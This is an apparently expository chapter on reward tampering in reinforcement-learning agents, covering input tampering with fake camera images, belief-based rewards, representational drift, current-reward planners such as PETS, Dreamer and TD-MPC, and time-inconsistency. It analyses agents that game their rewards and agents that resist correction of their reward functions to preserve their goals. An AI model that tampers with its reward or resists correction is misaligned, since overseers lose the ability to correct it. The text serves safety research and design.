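An agent may gain by input tampering even if nothing changes the reward function. In another variant of rocks-and-diamonds, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only the agent's tile and the eight around it. Each visit to one special tile puts a picture of a diamond over one of the nine squares in the camera's view, and each visit to another adds a picture of a rock. The pictures stay in front of the camera as the agent moves. The most rewarding plan is to memorize the way to the goal area, cover all nine squares with pictures of diamonds, and walk there without seeing the real tiles.

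Everitt and Hutter give pseudocode for two planners that apply the reward function to different inputs. Both have a model of how states change and what the camera shows in each state. They infer the current state from past actions and observations, then simulate every candidate policy, sampling the states and observations that would follow. The observation-based planner adds up $R(O_k)$, the reward function applied to the simulated camera views, while the belief-based planner adds up $R(S_k)$, the same function applied to the simulated states.

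An agent could push the grid's one real diamond into the goal area, or it could fake diamonds with pictures. If three goal tiles are in view when the agent arrives with its fakes, the observation-based planner scores faking at 3 per step and pushing the real diamond at 1. The belief-based planner scores faking at 0 because its model predicts that the goal area behind the pictures is empty.

Even with full query access to the current reward function, or to a perfectly protected copy of the initial one, the observation-based planner will still prefer fake views. Holding the function fixed makes no difference, because the same function scores the fake view in simulation today and will score it when it appears tomorrow. The agent has a slight reason not to cover the lens, since it needs the camera to find its way, but that reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

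Everitt and Hutter find it much harder to build an agent that applies the same remedy one step earlier, scoring every future state as the present, uncovered camera would show it. The reward function is usually a program that the designer can give the agent, but nobody has a program for the relation between the world and a camera image, which depends on optics, lighting and the arrangement of objects.

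Belief-based rewards come from Hibbard, whose agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the variables in that model. The paper tests the idea on a small example with a delusion box, Ring and Orseau's name for a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. The environment has three binary variables that run through a fixed cycle, except that one of them flips at random with a probability of 1% at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It leaves the delusion box off because using it would make its guesses worse. While the agent sees the real variables, it can work out the third exactly. With the box on, a random flip could make its forecast wrong after one step, and the forecast would become less reliable the longer the box stayed on.

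This result depends on the random flips. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe, so using the box would neither help nor hurt it. Hibbard works through two examples but doesn't prove the result for agents in general. Everitt and Hutter later gave a more general argument using influence diagrams, in which altered observations can affect a belief-based reward only through the agent's own later actions.

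The belief-based planner earns reward according to its beliefs, but it has no reason to deceive itself, because it scores plans by the states that its present model predicts. It would have a reason if it instead scored the beliefs it expects to hold later. Suppose a plan would leave the agent wrongly convinced that the goal area is full of diamonds. The present model predicts both the empty goal area and the agent's mistake, and the planner scores only the empty goal area.

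For this to work, the reward function must pick out the right part of the agent's model. In Hibbard's approach, the designer describes the relevant object in advance, by name or with pictures, and the agent searches its learned model for a match. The search can fail or find several candidates, and the match can change as the model improves. Everitt and Hutter add that a learned model may not separate the world from the camera that views it. A function meant to count the diamonds the agent believes exist could instead count whatever the model uses to represent diamond-shaped images, and the fakes would then earn reward again.

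### When the agent's internal representation changes

The pseudocode represents a state as something a designer can read, such as a list of positions, but a neural network represents it as a vector whose meaning depends on the encoder, which changes during training. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent's representation of its beliefs may change as it interacts with its environment. Suppose a network encodes the belief that the diamond is almost certainly in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. A reward function that subtracts the second number from the first gives this belief 0.8 before retraining and −0.8 afterward. If the two numbers have swapped roles, the agent now gets the most reward by keeping the diamond out of the goal area, even though neither the reward function nor the world has changed.

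Within a single round of planning, the encoder and the reward function still match. They stop matching at the next retraining, so the encoder is in effect part of the reward parameter. The agent's performance may show no sign of this beforehand. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines drift as a lasting change in how a network represents a task while its inputs, outputs and performance stay the same.

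*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measured how far a language model's representations moved by tracking its internal features against a fixed dictionary. The overlap between the features active at the start and those active later fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 and 0.060 at layer 27, so a reward function that reads a late layer is more exposed to these changes.

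Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured how this kind of change affects a fixed readout. They trained a language model to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof. In ten runs from the same starting model, it learned to answer "derivable" for at least 80% of the underivable statements. Before training, they had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal activations, and they left it unchanged. After training, the probe still scored a random derivable statement above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But the underivable statements' scores had risen, and with its old cutoff the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of them as derivable.

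A reward function built on that probe would still rank outcomes well, but it would reward many that it used to penalize. That matters whenever the agent has to choose between acting and doing nothing, or between ending an episode and continuing. The direction of the shift is also a concern, because the scores moved toward the answer that training rewarded. If an agent's reward depends on the same network that its training adjusts, training might raise the reward by changing the network's representation, with no change in the world.

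Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, avoided this by reading rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. They trained a language model to retract or correct its own false claims and used probes on the frozen copy to score the attempts. After 360 training steps, they ran the same probes on the trained model's activations to pick the best of 32 attempts, and the success rates barely changed. This is consistent with the misread statements in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, because picking the best attempt depends only on the ranking, which was preserved there too. Prasad and colleagues also never rewarded the trained model for its own activations.

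*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) compared the two arrangements. A small network used embeddings of the prompt and response to compute a bonus, which was added to a language model's reward. When the embeddings came from a frozen encoder, the variance of the bonus over 1,000 training steps was 0.002, and the final model won 90.8% of its comparisons on a standard benchmark. When they came from the model being trained, the variance was 0.087 and the win rate was 87.1%. A frozen encoder returns the same embedding for the same text, so the variance of 0.002 presumably reflects changes in the responses. The results come from a single base model, and the bonus was only one part of the reward.

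A frozen encoder can't represent anything the agent learns later, so the reward function can't take that learning into account. The encoder may also be poorly suited to scoring. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) points out that planners often assume a smaller distance between embeddings means real progress toward the goal. Some researchers retrain the encoder until this holds, while others keep it fixed and learn a better cost function on top of it. Only the second approach preserves the meaning of an existing reward function.

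Other methods try to stabilize an encoder while it is still learning. In *VIGOR* (2026), the world model, the Q-value networks and the planner all use the same encoder, so its drift affects every multistep rollout. The system penalizes differences between the encodings of a lightly altered and a heavily altered version of the same video frame. This makes the encoder more consistent across altered images, but it doesn't by itself keep the encodings compatible with a reward function trained on an earlier version of the encoder.

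Everitt and Hutter suggest continually training the reward function on human feedback about the agent's internal states, so that it stays matched to the encoder as the encoder changes. But this would again let the agent influence its feedback. A designer could instead keep a set of raw observations, score them with the old encoder and reward function, and fit a new reward function to those scores using the new encoder's embeddings. This would need no new feedback, though errors in the fit could build up with each retraining.

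## Scoring a model's rollouts with the current reward function

Once an agent can query its reward function about predicted states, an ordinary planner needs only small changes to become a current-reward planner. Everitt and Hutter give pseudocode for a standard planner and a TI-ignoring current-reward planner, which differ in what they predict and how they score it.

| At time $t$ | Standard planner | Current-reward planner |
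|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the state and a model that predicts rewards | the state, a model that predicts proper states, the rule $R$ and the present parameter $\Theta_t$ |
| Prediction for each policy | $R_{t+1}, \dots, R_m$ | $S_{t+1}, \dots, S_m$ |
| Score of each policy | expected value of $\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R_i$ | expected value of $\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \Theta_t)$ |
| Choice | the policy with the highest score | the policy with the highest score |
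| Action | the first action of that policy | the first action of that policy |

### The two planners line by line

Both planners go through every possible policy. For each one, the standard planner predicts the rewards the agent would observe and adds them up. The current-reward planner instead predicts the proper states and computes $R(S_i; \Theta_t)$ for each. This relabels the rollout, because the planner counts the reward that the current function assigns to each predicted state, even if the agent would actually receive a different reward there.

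From there the procedures are the same. If outcomes are partly random, the planner averages over many sampled rollouts. It picks the best policy, carries out only the first action, observes the resulting state and plans again. The current-reward planner rereads the reward parameter each time it plans.

The current-reward planner never predicts the reward parameter. It doesn't need to, because of the earlier assumption that $\Theta$ has no effect on the proper state, and because it plans as if all its later choices will serve $\Theta_t$. A TI-considering planner has to predict the parameter and work backward from the last step, as the next section explains. The current-reward planner does need the parameter's current value, and Everitt and colleagues remark that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the reward parameter.

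A planner can have the real reward program without being a current-reward planner. In an earlier version of Everitt and Hutter's pseudocode, the standard planner has the program, but it simulates the full state of the world, including the reward parameter, and scores each predicted state with the parameter predicted for that moment. A designer could build this planner by accident if the simulator includes the file where the parameter is stored.

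### The switch example under both planners

In the switch example there are three plans to compare.

| Plan | Standard planner | Current-reward planner at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Take the diamond at once | 1 | 1 |
| Press, then take the diamond | $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ | $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ |
| Press, then take the rock | $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ | $0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$ |

The standard planner presses the switch and goes for the rock. The current-reward planner takes the diamond at once.

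The planner only slightly prefers taking the diamond at once to pressing the switch first, and only because it discounts delayed reward. Without discounting, the two plans would tie, and the planner might press the switch on its way to a diamond. The score of 0.9 for pressing first also assumes that the agent would still pursue the diamond after the press, although by then its reward function would favor the rock. The next section discusses that assumption.

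### Reward predictors that have seen tampering

As the previous section explained, a model trained to predict observed rewards learns to predict the reward from tampering once its data include examples of it. A planner that uses these predictions to choose actions will soon tamper when it predicts that tampering yields the most reward.

Suppose the agent has pressed the switch and taken the rock once, and its predictor now returns 10 for the rock. The planner immediately scores pressing the switch and taking the rock at 9, so it will press in the next episode. After the same episode, the Q-learner from the earlier section still valued pressing at 0, because Q-learning moves the reward back one state at a time. The planner includes the reward in every rollout that reaches the rock. Even if the agent has never pressed the switch itself, the predictor can learn the 10 from training data that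 include a log of another program pressing it.

Everitt and Hutter consider a learned model of the state transitions safe. A designer may also want a learned reward predictor, for instance because the reward function needs camera images and the model predicts only embeddings. In that case, the designer can score each stored observation with the current reward function and train the predictor on those scores instead of the rewards the agent received. The rock that gave a reward of 10 then has a score of −1 in the training data. A predictor trained this way approximates a single function, even on data the agent collected after tampering, though it may still be wrong about states unlike any in the data.

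### The value added at the end of a rollout

The pseudocode follows every rollout to the end of the episode. Practical planners usually look only a few steps ahead, because prediction errors build up and long rollouts take time to compute. To account for everything after the last predicted step, they add a learned value estimate. With a horizon of $H$ steps, the score of a plan is

$$\sum_{u=0}^{H-1} \gamma^u\, \hat R_u + \gamma^H\, V(S_{t+H})$$

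where $\hat R_u$ is the reward assigned to the $u$-th predicted step. A current-reward planner computes every $\hat R_u$ with the current function. But if ordinary temporal-difference learning produced $V$, the last term still estimates a sum of observed rewards.

In the switch example, a planner that looks one step ahead correctly scores the press at 0. The learned value of the state after the press is 10, so the plan scores $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the planner tampers even though it scored every predicted step with the current reward function.

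Looking two steps ahead fixes the problem here because the rollout then covers both steps, leaving no later rewards to estimate. In longer tasks, a rollout can rarely cover every step. If the changed function gave a reward of 10 on every step forever, the learned value would be $10/(1-0.9) = 100$, and a planner with a six-step horizon would still add $0.9^6 \times 100 \approx 53$ to the score of any plan that pressed the switch in time.

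Some planners reintroduce the leak by combining several horizons, even when a longer rollout alone would remove it. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) averages a plan's scores over every horizon up to the longest, so that the planner depends less on the value at any one depth. Suppose such a planner looks up to two steps ahead in the switch example and takes its values from observed reward. Pressing the switch and then taking the diamond scores 9 at a horizon of one and 0.9 at a horizon of two, for an average of 4.95. Taking the diamond at once scores 1 at both horizons, so the planner presses the switch.

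Dreamer, a family of agents that learn by practicing inside their own world model, also mixes horizons. Its learning target, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is

$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma \left( (1 - \lambda)\, V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda} \right)$$

where $z$ is the model's internal state and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the longer rollouts get. With a typical $\lambda$ of 0.95, the learned value of the next state has a weight of only 5%. Yet with a value of 10 left over from observed reward, pressing and then taking the diamond comes out at $0.9 \times (0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 1) \approx 1.3$, which again beats taking the diamond at once.

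The fix is to learn the value from the current reward function's scores too. The target for a state then uses $R(S'; \Theta_k)$ as its reward. The value after the press converges to 1, and all of these methods score pressing at 0.9. The agent can rescore a rollout as soon as the current reward function changes, but it has to relearn its values or plan with outdated ones.

### Planners that already use a specified function

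Some existing planners come close to the current-reward design, although their creators had other reasons for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which learns only how states change. Five neural networks, each trained on a different resampling of the data, predict the next state. For every candidate sequence of actions, PETS uses the networks to simulate 20 trajectories from the current state, applies a given reward function to each predicted state and action, and averages the totals. It then samples new candidates close to the best ones, repeats this a few times, takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. It adds no value estimate at the end of a trajectory, and it stores states, actions and next states but no rewards.

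PETS therefore has neither leak. To make it a current-reward planner, a designer would have to score the whole rollout with the present $\Theta_t$ rather than the parameter in the predicted state. Nothing would need retraining, even after the reward function changed. On a simulated running task, PETS matched the model-free methods soft actor-critic and PPO with 8 and 125 times fewer samples, respectively. Everitt and Hutter cite it as an example of how a known reward function can speed up learning, since the agent has only the dynamics left to learn. However, PETS doesn't account for outcomes beyond its planning horizon.

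The robot system in *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) separates learning from scoring even more clearly. A robot arm pushed objects around at random, without any reward, and a model learned to predict the camera images that would follow a sequence of actions. A user set a task only afterward, for example by clicking on an object and on the spot where it should go. The planner then searched for the actions that minimized the predicted distance between the object and that spot, summed over the rollout. Users could also supply a goal image or train a classifier on a few pictures of success, and the same model served all these tasks.

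Later experiments confirm that researchers can replace the scoring function without changing the rest of the system. *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020) compares a learned measure of distance to the goal with a pixel-by-pixel difference, using the same dynamics model and planning setup. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026), a planner that measured progress by the plain distance between embeddings got stuck at a wall. With a better measure and everything else unchanged, it went through the doorway instead.

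These results support the claim that current-reward planning is practical, because they show that a fixed world model can be used with a scoring function it was never trained with. They don't test whether the exchange prevents tampering, because none of the robots or simulated bodies could change its reward function. Visual foresight also scores predicted images, so it would be open to input tampering if the arm could cover the camera with a picture of the goal.

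### Systems that learn their rewards and values

Other model-based systems learn both rewards and values from experience, so they may have both leaks. Converting these systems takes more work, and the amount depends on which parts of the system the rewards have shaped.

According to *DiffDreamer* (2026), the third version of Dreamer trains its policy and value estimate entirely on rollouts imagined by its world model, with returns computed from predicted rewards. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded games without interacting with the game. A small network called the reward head learned to predict rewards that the researchers had derived from events logged in the recordings. The world model then generated new play and the reward head labeled it with predicted rewards,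 while only the policy and the value head kept learning. The agent obtained a diamond in 0.7% of its hour-long games, and was the first agent trained only on recordings to do so.

A current-reward version of Dreamer 4 would label the imagined rollouts with the current reward function instead of the reward head. The value head learns from those labels, so retraining it from scratch on them would also close the second leak. The main network stays frozen during this training, so the embeddings don't drift away from the reward function. Some related agents, such as the one in *Perception into Imagination* (2026), also compute values on replayed experience, so a designer would have to replace the rewards stored there too.

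Dreamer uses its model to train a policy, whereas PETS uses its model to choose each action. If the current reward function changed, PETS would use the new one to choose its next action. A version of Dreamer converted to score rollouts with the current reward function would keep acting on the old one until its policy had trained enough on the new rewards.

*Dream to Remember* (2026) comes close to such a conversion. When its robot policy trains inside the world model, the reward comes from a separate classifier that uses frozen embeddings to classify whether the robot has completed the task.

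Another family, TD-MPC, combines short rollouts with temporal-difference learning. Its second version, TD-MPC2, has five learned parts, which *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) lists as an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward model, a terminal value and a policy that suggests actions. The reward model and the value are trained on observed rewards stored in a buffer of past experience. Replacing the reward model would therefore leave the second leak open until the value had been relearned from relabeled experience. The policy would also need retraining, because it learns to choose actions with high values. Its suggestions matter less, since the planner scores them like any other candidates, but the planner also evaluates the terminal value at an action the policy picks. *Valdi* (2026), a successor, uses a value for states instead of state-action pairs, which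 simplifies the code but doesn't affect the leak.

EfficientTDMPC, the successor by Evers and colleagues, would be easier to convert. It computes its value targets with its own reward model, so replacing that model with the current reward function would relabel the targets automatically. It also periodically replans from stored states to give its policy fresher examples. If the current reward function scored those plans, the same routine would adapt the policy after the function changed.

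The encoder and the dynamics model are harder to deal with. TD-MPC trains them together with the reward and value networks. Its value-equivalent training, which Evers and colleagues describe as the style of MuZero, DeepMind's planner for board games and Atari, couples them closely. The reward and value networks train on states that the dynamics model has predicted, so they learn to compensate for its mistakes. A reward function trained only on embeddings of real observations would not. *Perception into Imagination* contains a training method that could help. It rolls the model forward along recorded actions without new observations and trains only the reward head on the resulting states. A designer could do the same with scores from the current reward function as the targets.

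Scoring rollouts with the current reward function works only if the model has kept the information that function needs. Suppose a rocks-and-diamonds agent has trained mostly after the flip, when rocks and diamonds both give a reward of +1. Training a model only to predict rewards and values doesn't require it to represent the two differently, and if it represents them identically, no reward function can separate them afterward. TD-MPC2 is less exposed to this problem because it also learns to predict its own next embedding, but unlike Dreamer, it has no decoder for reconstructing observations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a related problem with MuZero's training objective, which does nothing to keep the model accurate once the policy has moved away from the one that produced the data. A new reward function would move the policy in this way.

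The last column of the following table is an inference from how each system works. The published tests of these systems use games, simulated bodies and a robot arm, and the agent can't alter its reward function in them.

| System | Score of each predicted step | Value at the end of the rollout | Changes for a current-reward version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | given function | none | use $\Theta_t$ throughout each rollout |
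| Visual foresight | cost set by the user | none | keep the cost fixed within each plan |
| Dreamer 4 | learned from recorded rewards | learned from predicted rewards | replace the reward head; retrain value and policy in imagination |
| TD-MPC2 | learned from stored rewards | learned from stored rewards | replace the reward model; relearn value and policy from relabeled experience; check the encoder |
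| MuZero | learned from observed rewards | learned alongside the rewards | replace or retrain every part, probably including the model |

### Plans that the planner overrates

One objection to scoring rollouts this way is that a planner searches for high scores, and a high score can come from an error. Suppose 512 candidate plans are equally good, but each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. TD-MPC planners compare about this many plans in each round of their search, then look for more plans like the highest-scoring ones.

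The errors can be in the dynamics model, the value estimate or the reward function, and those in the value estimate can be very large. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% too high for a trotting dog and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with hands. They attribute this to a mismatch between the planner, which collects the data, and the policy whose value the system estimates. The planner rarely goes where the policy would, so the agent collects too little data there to correct the estimates. Their remedy, fewer than ten lines of code, keeps the policy close to actions the agent has tried, and it greatly improved performance on the humanoid tasks.

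Ensembles are another common remedy. Several networks learn to make the same prediction from different starting points or different samples of the data, and the planner averages their outputs so that it can't exploit any single network's errors. In Chua and colleagues' comparisons, a single network with no representation of uncertainty gave the worst results. Evers and colleagues found that adding an ensemble of dynamics models to an existing TD-MPC planner improved its performance over the course of training by 10% with two models, 22% with four and 33% with eight.

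A planner can also be pessimistic, which means that it marks down plans whose scores are uncertain. When Evers and colleagues' system replans from stored states, it can maximize

$$\hat Q - \beta\, \hat\sigma$$

where $\hat Q$ is the average score across the ensemble, $\hat\sigma$ measures how much the members disagree, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This helped on tasks where an episode can end early but not on others, and too strong a penalty gave back part of the gain. TD-MPC2 has a simpler safeguard. It trains five value networks and, as *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) explains, uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in its learning targets. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the terminal value itself when the value networks disagree.

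None of this stops the two leaks. In the switch example, all five value networks would converge on 10 for the state after the press, because 10 is the correct estimate of the observed reward, so the penalty for disagreement would be zero. Overestimation and tampering both produce a score that is too high by the designer's standards, but only overestimation is a prediction error.

In Lin and colleagues' bound on a planner's losses, the contribution of dynamics errors grows with the horizon $H$, while the contribution of value errors shrinks by the factor $\gamma^H$. Shortening the rollout therefore leaves less room for dynamics errors but makes the planner rely more on the terminal value. If a current-reward planner's terminal value still reflects observed reward, a shorter rollout makes its choices depend more on observed reward.

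Errors in the reward function are the hardest to correct. If the agent tries a plan that the dynamics model or value estimate overrated, the outcome reveals the mistake. But an agent that reaches a state overrated by the implemented reward function receives the same inflated score again, so someone has to notice the error and correct the function. A planner may find such states sooner than a model-free agent would, because it can query the function about states it has never visited, including predicted states that could never occur.

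Ebert and colleagues encountered this kind of reward error with their robot. When the cost was the pixel-by-pixel difference between the predicted image and a goal image, the planner often moved the arm to its position in the goal image and ignored the object, because the arm and its shadow took up more of the picture than the object did. A better cost function, such as the distance between the marked object and its destination, fixed the problem.

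*Dream to Remember* limits how much a policy can gain from its success classifier by ending each imagined rollout once the classifier is more than 90% confident. Dreamer 4 penalizes its policy for straying from the behavior it learned from human players, which keeps the policy closer to situations the reward head was trained on. A designer could also train several reward functions on the same feedback and penalize plans that they score differently. EfficientTDMPC applies such a penalty only to its dynamics models and value networks, because it has a single reward head. Comparing reward functions would not reveal errors that they all share, which could arise if the feedback favored the wrong outcome.

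## What the value estimate assumes about later changes to the reward function

The current-reward planner in the previous section valued pressing the switch at 0.9 because it assumed the agent would take the diamond afterward, but the changed reward function would lead the agent to take the rock. Scoring every outcome with the current reward function therefore does not determine which choices the planner should assume the agent will make after the function changes.

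### An agent that undoes its own work

A current-reward agent rereads the reward parameter at every step, so a change in the parameter can make it drop a plan halfway through. Everitt and Hutter call this time-inconsistency. In their example, the reward function rewards an agent for both rocks and diamonds until some step $t$, and only for diamonds afterward. The agent may bring rocks to the goal area before the change, then drag them out afterward to make space for diamonds. Each action makes sense under the reward function in force at the time, but the later actions undo much of the earlier work.

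The agent at each step can be treated as a separate player in a game. Player 1 chooses $A_1$ to reach states with high reward under $\Theta_1$, player 2 chooses $A_2$ to reach states with high reward under $\Theta_2$, and so on. A TI-considering planner predicts what the later players will do. A TI-ignoring planner assumes that they all share player 1's reward function.

### Three values for one press

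The TI-considering planner uses backward induction, which begins with the last decision and works toward the present. For every state $s$, reward parameter $\theta$ and action $a$ that could occur at step $k$, it computes

$$Q^*_k(s,\theta,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{i=k+1}^{m} R(S_i;\theta)\;\middle|\;s,\theta,a,\pi^*_{k+1},\dots,\pi^*_m\right]$$

where $\pi^*_{k+1},\dots,\pi^*_m$ are the choices it has already worked out for the later steps. It stores the best action for each pair of state and parameter, then moves one step earlier. When it reaches the present, it looks up the action for the actual state and parameter.

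Ordinary backward induction keeps a single value for each state because every step uses the same reward function. Here the reward function can differ between steps, so the same state can have different values. In the switch example, the planner begins with the state after the press. The function in force there gives 10 for the rock and 1 for the diamond, so the planner records "take the rock". It then moves back to the start, keeping that decision but not the 10. The function in force at the start gives the rock −1, so pressing is worth $0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$.

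The three planners differ in which reward function makes the later choice and which one scores it:

| Planner | Choice after the press | Score of that choice | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | changed function: rock | changed function: 10 | 9 |
| TI-considering | changed function: rock | original function: −1 | −0.9 |
| TI-ignoring | original function: diamond | original function: 1 | 0.9 |

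Both current-reward planners still take the diamond at the start, because it is worth 1.

The TI-ignoring estimate is counterfactual, since it describes choices that the agent won't make. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), which their 2019 paper replaced, expresses the difference in causal notation, where $do(\cdot)$ means setting something by intervention. The TI-considering value of a policy $\pi$ is the expected utility given $do(\pi_t = \pi)$, where the agent adopts the policy now but its actions may later change it. The TI-ignoring value is the expected utility given $do(\pi_{t:\infty} = \pi)$, where the policy stays fixed forever. The report calls agents that use these values self-corruption aware and self-corruption unaware, respectively. Everitt and colleagues called them realistic and ignorant in 2016.

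"Ignorant" is a little misleading because, as Everitt and colleagues note, an agent can correctly predict its own modification and still optimize the ignorant value. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a family of designs around this separation. The agent learns about the real world but plans in a deliberately different model, then performs in reality the action that is best in that model. In one design, people can keep improving the reward function through an input terminal, and the planning model suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate that process. Similarly, a TI-ignoring planner may have excellent information about the switch, but it scores its plans in a world where pressing the switch has no effect on its later choices.

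### When the short way crosses the switch

A small change to the example makes the two current-reward agents behave differently. Suppose the diamond and the rock lie side by side, out of reach at the start, and the switch is a tile on the shortest path to them. The path across the switch takes two moves, so a reward at its end is multiplied by 0.9, while a path around the switch takes three moves, so the reward is multiplied by 0.81.

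The TI-ignoring agent assigns a value of 0.9 to reaching the diamond by the short path and 0.81 by the long one, so it takes the short path and walks over the switch. At the next step, it rereads its reward parameter, which now gives a reward of 10 for the rock, and takes the rock. The episode was worth −0.9 under its original reward function. The TI-considering agent predicts this outcome, values the short path at −0.9, and takes the long path.

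The TI-ignoring agent had no incentive to change its reward function. It crossed the switch because doing so saved one move, and would have been indifferent between two paths of the same length. The TI-considering agent would take a detour of any length, because even a heavily discounted diamond is worth more than −0.9. If there were no way around the switch, it would stay where it was and collect nothing.

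Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this indifference. If two policies act alike in the world but modify the agent differently, an ignorant agent gives them the same value. It therefore may or may not modify itself at any step, and its objective sets no limit on how badly the modified agent performs. Their example is an agent that damages its own circuitry.

Hibbard assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that under this condition the result holds even for ignorant agents, because an agent never modifies itself when there is a tie. The condition helps when a modification is a separate act with no other benefit, but it would not help at the switch, where the path that changes the reward function is better by 0.09 for a reason unrelated to that function.

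### The assumptions behind the two claims

In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter claim that a TI-considering current-reward agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its reward function (Claim 2), and that a TI-ignoring one has no instrumental goal to influence it (Claim 3). An instrumental goal appears in the influence diagram as a directed path of the kind described earlier.

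For the TI-considering agent, the path runs through its own next action:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

where $R_3$ is the score that $\Theta_1$ gives to $S_3$. If the second action is needed to bring a diamond to the goal area, the agent has a reason to make sure that it will still want diamonds by then. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would tend to preserve their goals for this reason.

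The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose $A_2$ to maximize reward under $\Theta_1$. Knowing $\Theta_2$ therefore doesn't help it choose $A_2$, so the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ is removed from the diagram, which breaks the path.

Between them, the claims rest on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
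- It is uninformative, so learning its later value tells the agent nothing useful about the state.
- It is state-based, so the score depends on the proper state and not on the reward parameter itself.

Both claims can fail if the reward function isn't private. Suppose a supplier can read the agent's reward function and will deliver ten diamonds only if that function would make the agent hand five of them back. The agent currently wants to keep every diamond, so it gets none. A TI-considering agent predicts that if it changed its function, it would receive ten diamonds and return five. That outcome is worth 5 under its current function, so it has a reason to make the change. A TI-ignoring agent also wants the change, contrary to Claim 3, but it overestimates the benefit at 10 because it plans to keep all the diamonds.

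Claim 3 can also fail if a new reward function gives the agent information about its environment. Suppose the agent must open one of two closed boxes, one containing a diamond and the other a rock. Under its current reward function, opening a box at random is worth 0 on average. The agent can also use a move to request an update to its reward function, and the designer's update happens to reveal which box holds the diamond. The TI-ignoring agent plans to use this information to do better under its current function, so requesting the update is worth 0.9. The agent therefore has a reason to influence its reward function, even though it evaluates outcomes only by the current one.

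A reward function that isn't state-based can give the agent a direct reason to set the parameter one way or another. A designer might do this deliberately by adding a penalty for any self-modification. Everitt and colleagues see advantages in not needing such a penalty. Some modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that produces the same behavior with less computation, and it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those.

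When an agent's reward function scores beliefs, retraining its predictive model can change what a belief vector means, which also makes the agent time-inconsistent. According to Everitt and Hutter, a TI-considering agent may therefore try to keep its model from changing. If it is also TI-considering about its reward function, it could instead match every change to the model with a corresponding change to the reward function. A TI-ignoring agent has neither goal if its reward function is fixed and its model is private. In principle, a designer can build an agent that takes account of changes to either the model or the reward function and ignores changes to the other.

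### Protection against damage, resistance to correction

A designer should want the agent to protect its reward function only if the function is right. An agent that preserves its function does well in the 2019 version of rocks-and-diamonds, where the reward parameters start out right, and badly in the 2021 version, where they start out wrong.

The same reversal occurs on the path across the switch if we swap the columns of the reward table. The agent now starts with a mistaken reward function that assigns 10 to the rock, and crossing the switch corrects this to −1. The reward for the diamond is 1 throughout.

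| Effect of the switch | Agent | Value of crossing | Value of going around | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages a correct function | TI-ignoring | 0.9 | 0.81 | crosses, takes the rock |
| Damages a correct function | TI-considering | −0.9 | 0.81 | goes around, takes the diamond |
| Corrects a mistaken function | TI-ignoring | 9 | 8.1 | crosses, takes the diamond |
| Corrects a mistaken function | TI-considering | 0.9 | 8.1 | goes around, takes the rock |

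In the last row, the agent predicts that after the correction it would take the diamond, which has a much lower reward than the rock under its mistaken function. It would still avoid the correction if the path around it took 23 moves.

The TI-considering agent can't distinguish damage to its reward function from correction of it, because both lead to choices that the current one scores lower. Everitt and Hutter conclude that an agent can generally both protect itself and stay open to correction only if it can recognize which changes come from its user.

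Resistance to change can also affect agents that are supposed to keep learning. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose utility function improves as it learns more about what people want. If each improvement replaces the old function, a realistic agent would rather modify itself to stop learning, because it expects more utility, as measured by its present function, if that function is never replaced. Such an agent may also remove its own random exploration. Exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, but the agent may need it to correct a wrong model of the world.

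A TI-considering agent has advantages when its reward function is good. Everitt and Hutter (2018) expect it to guard against hackers and to take care not to corrupt its reward function while improving its own code. A TI-ignoring agent would do neither. It also wouldn't try to improve itself, since it ignores how better software would benefit its later choices. Everitt and Hutter add that a TI-ignoring agent won't resist being made TI-considering, whereas a TI-considering agent will resist the opposite change. A designer who is unsure which to build could therefore start with a TI-ignoring agent and convert it later.

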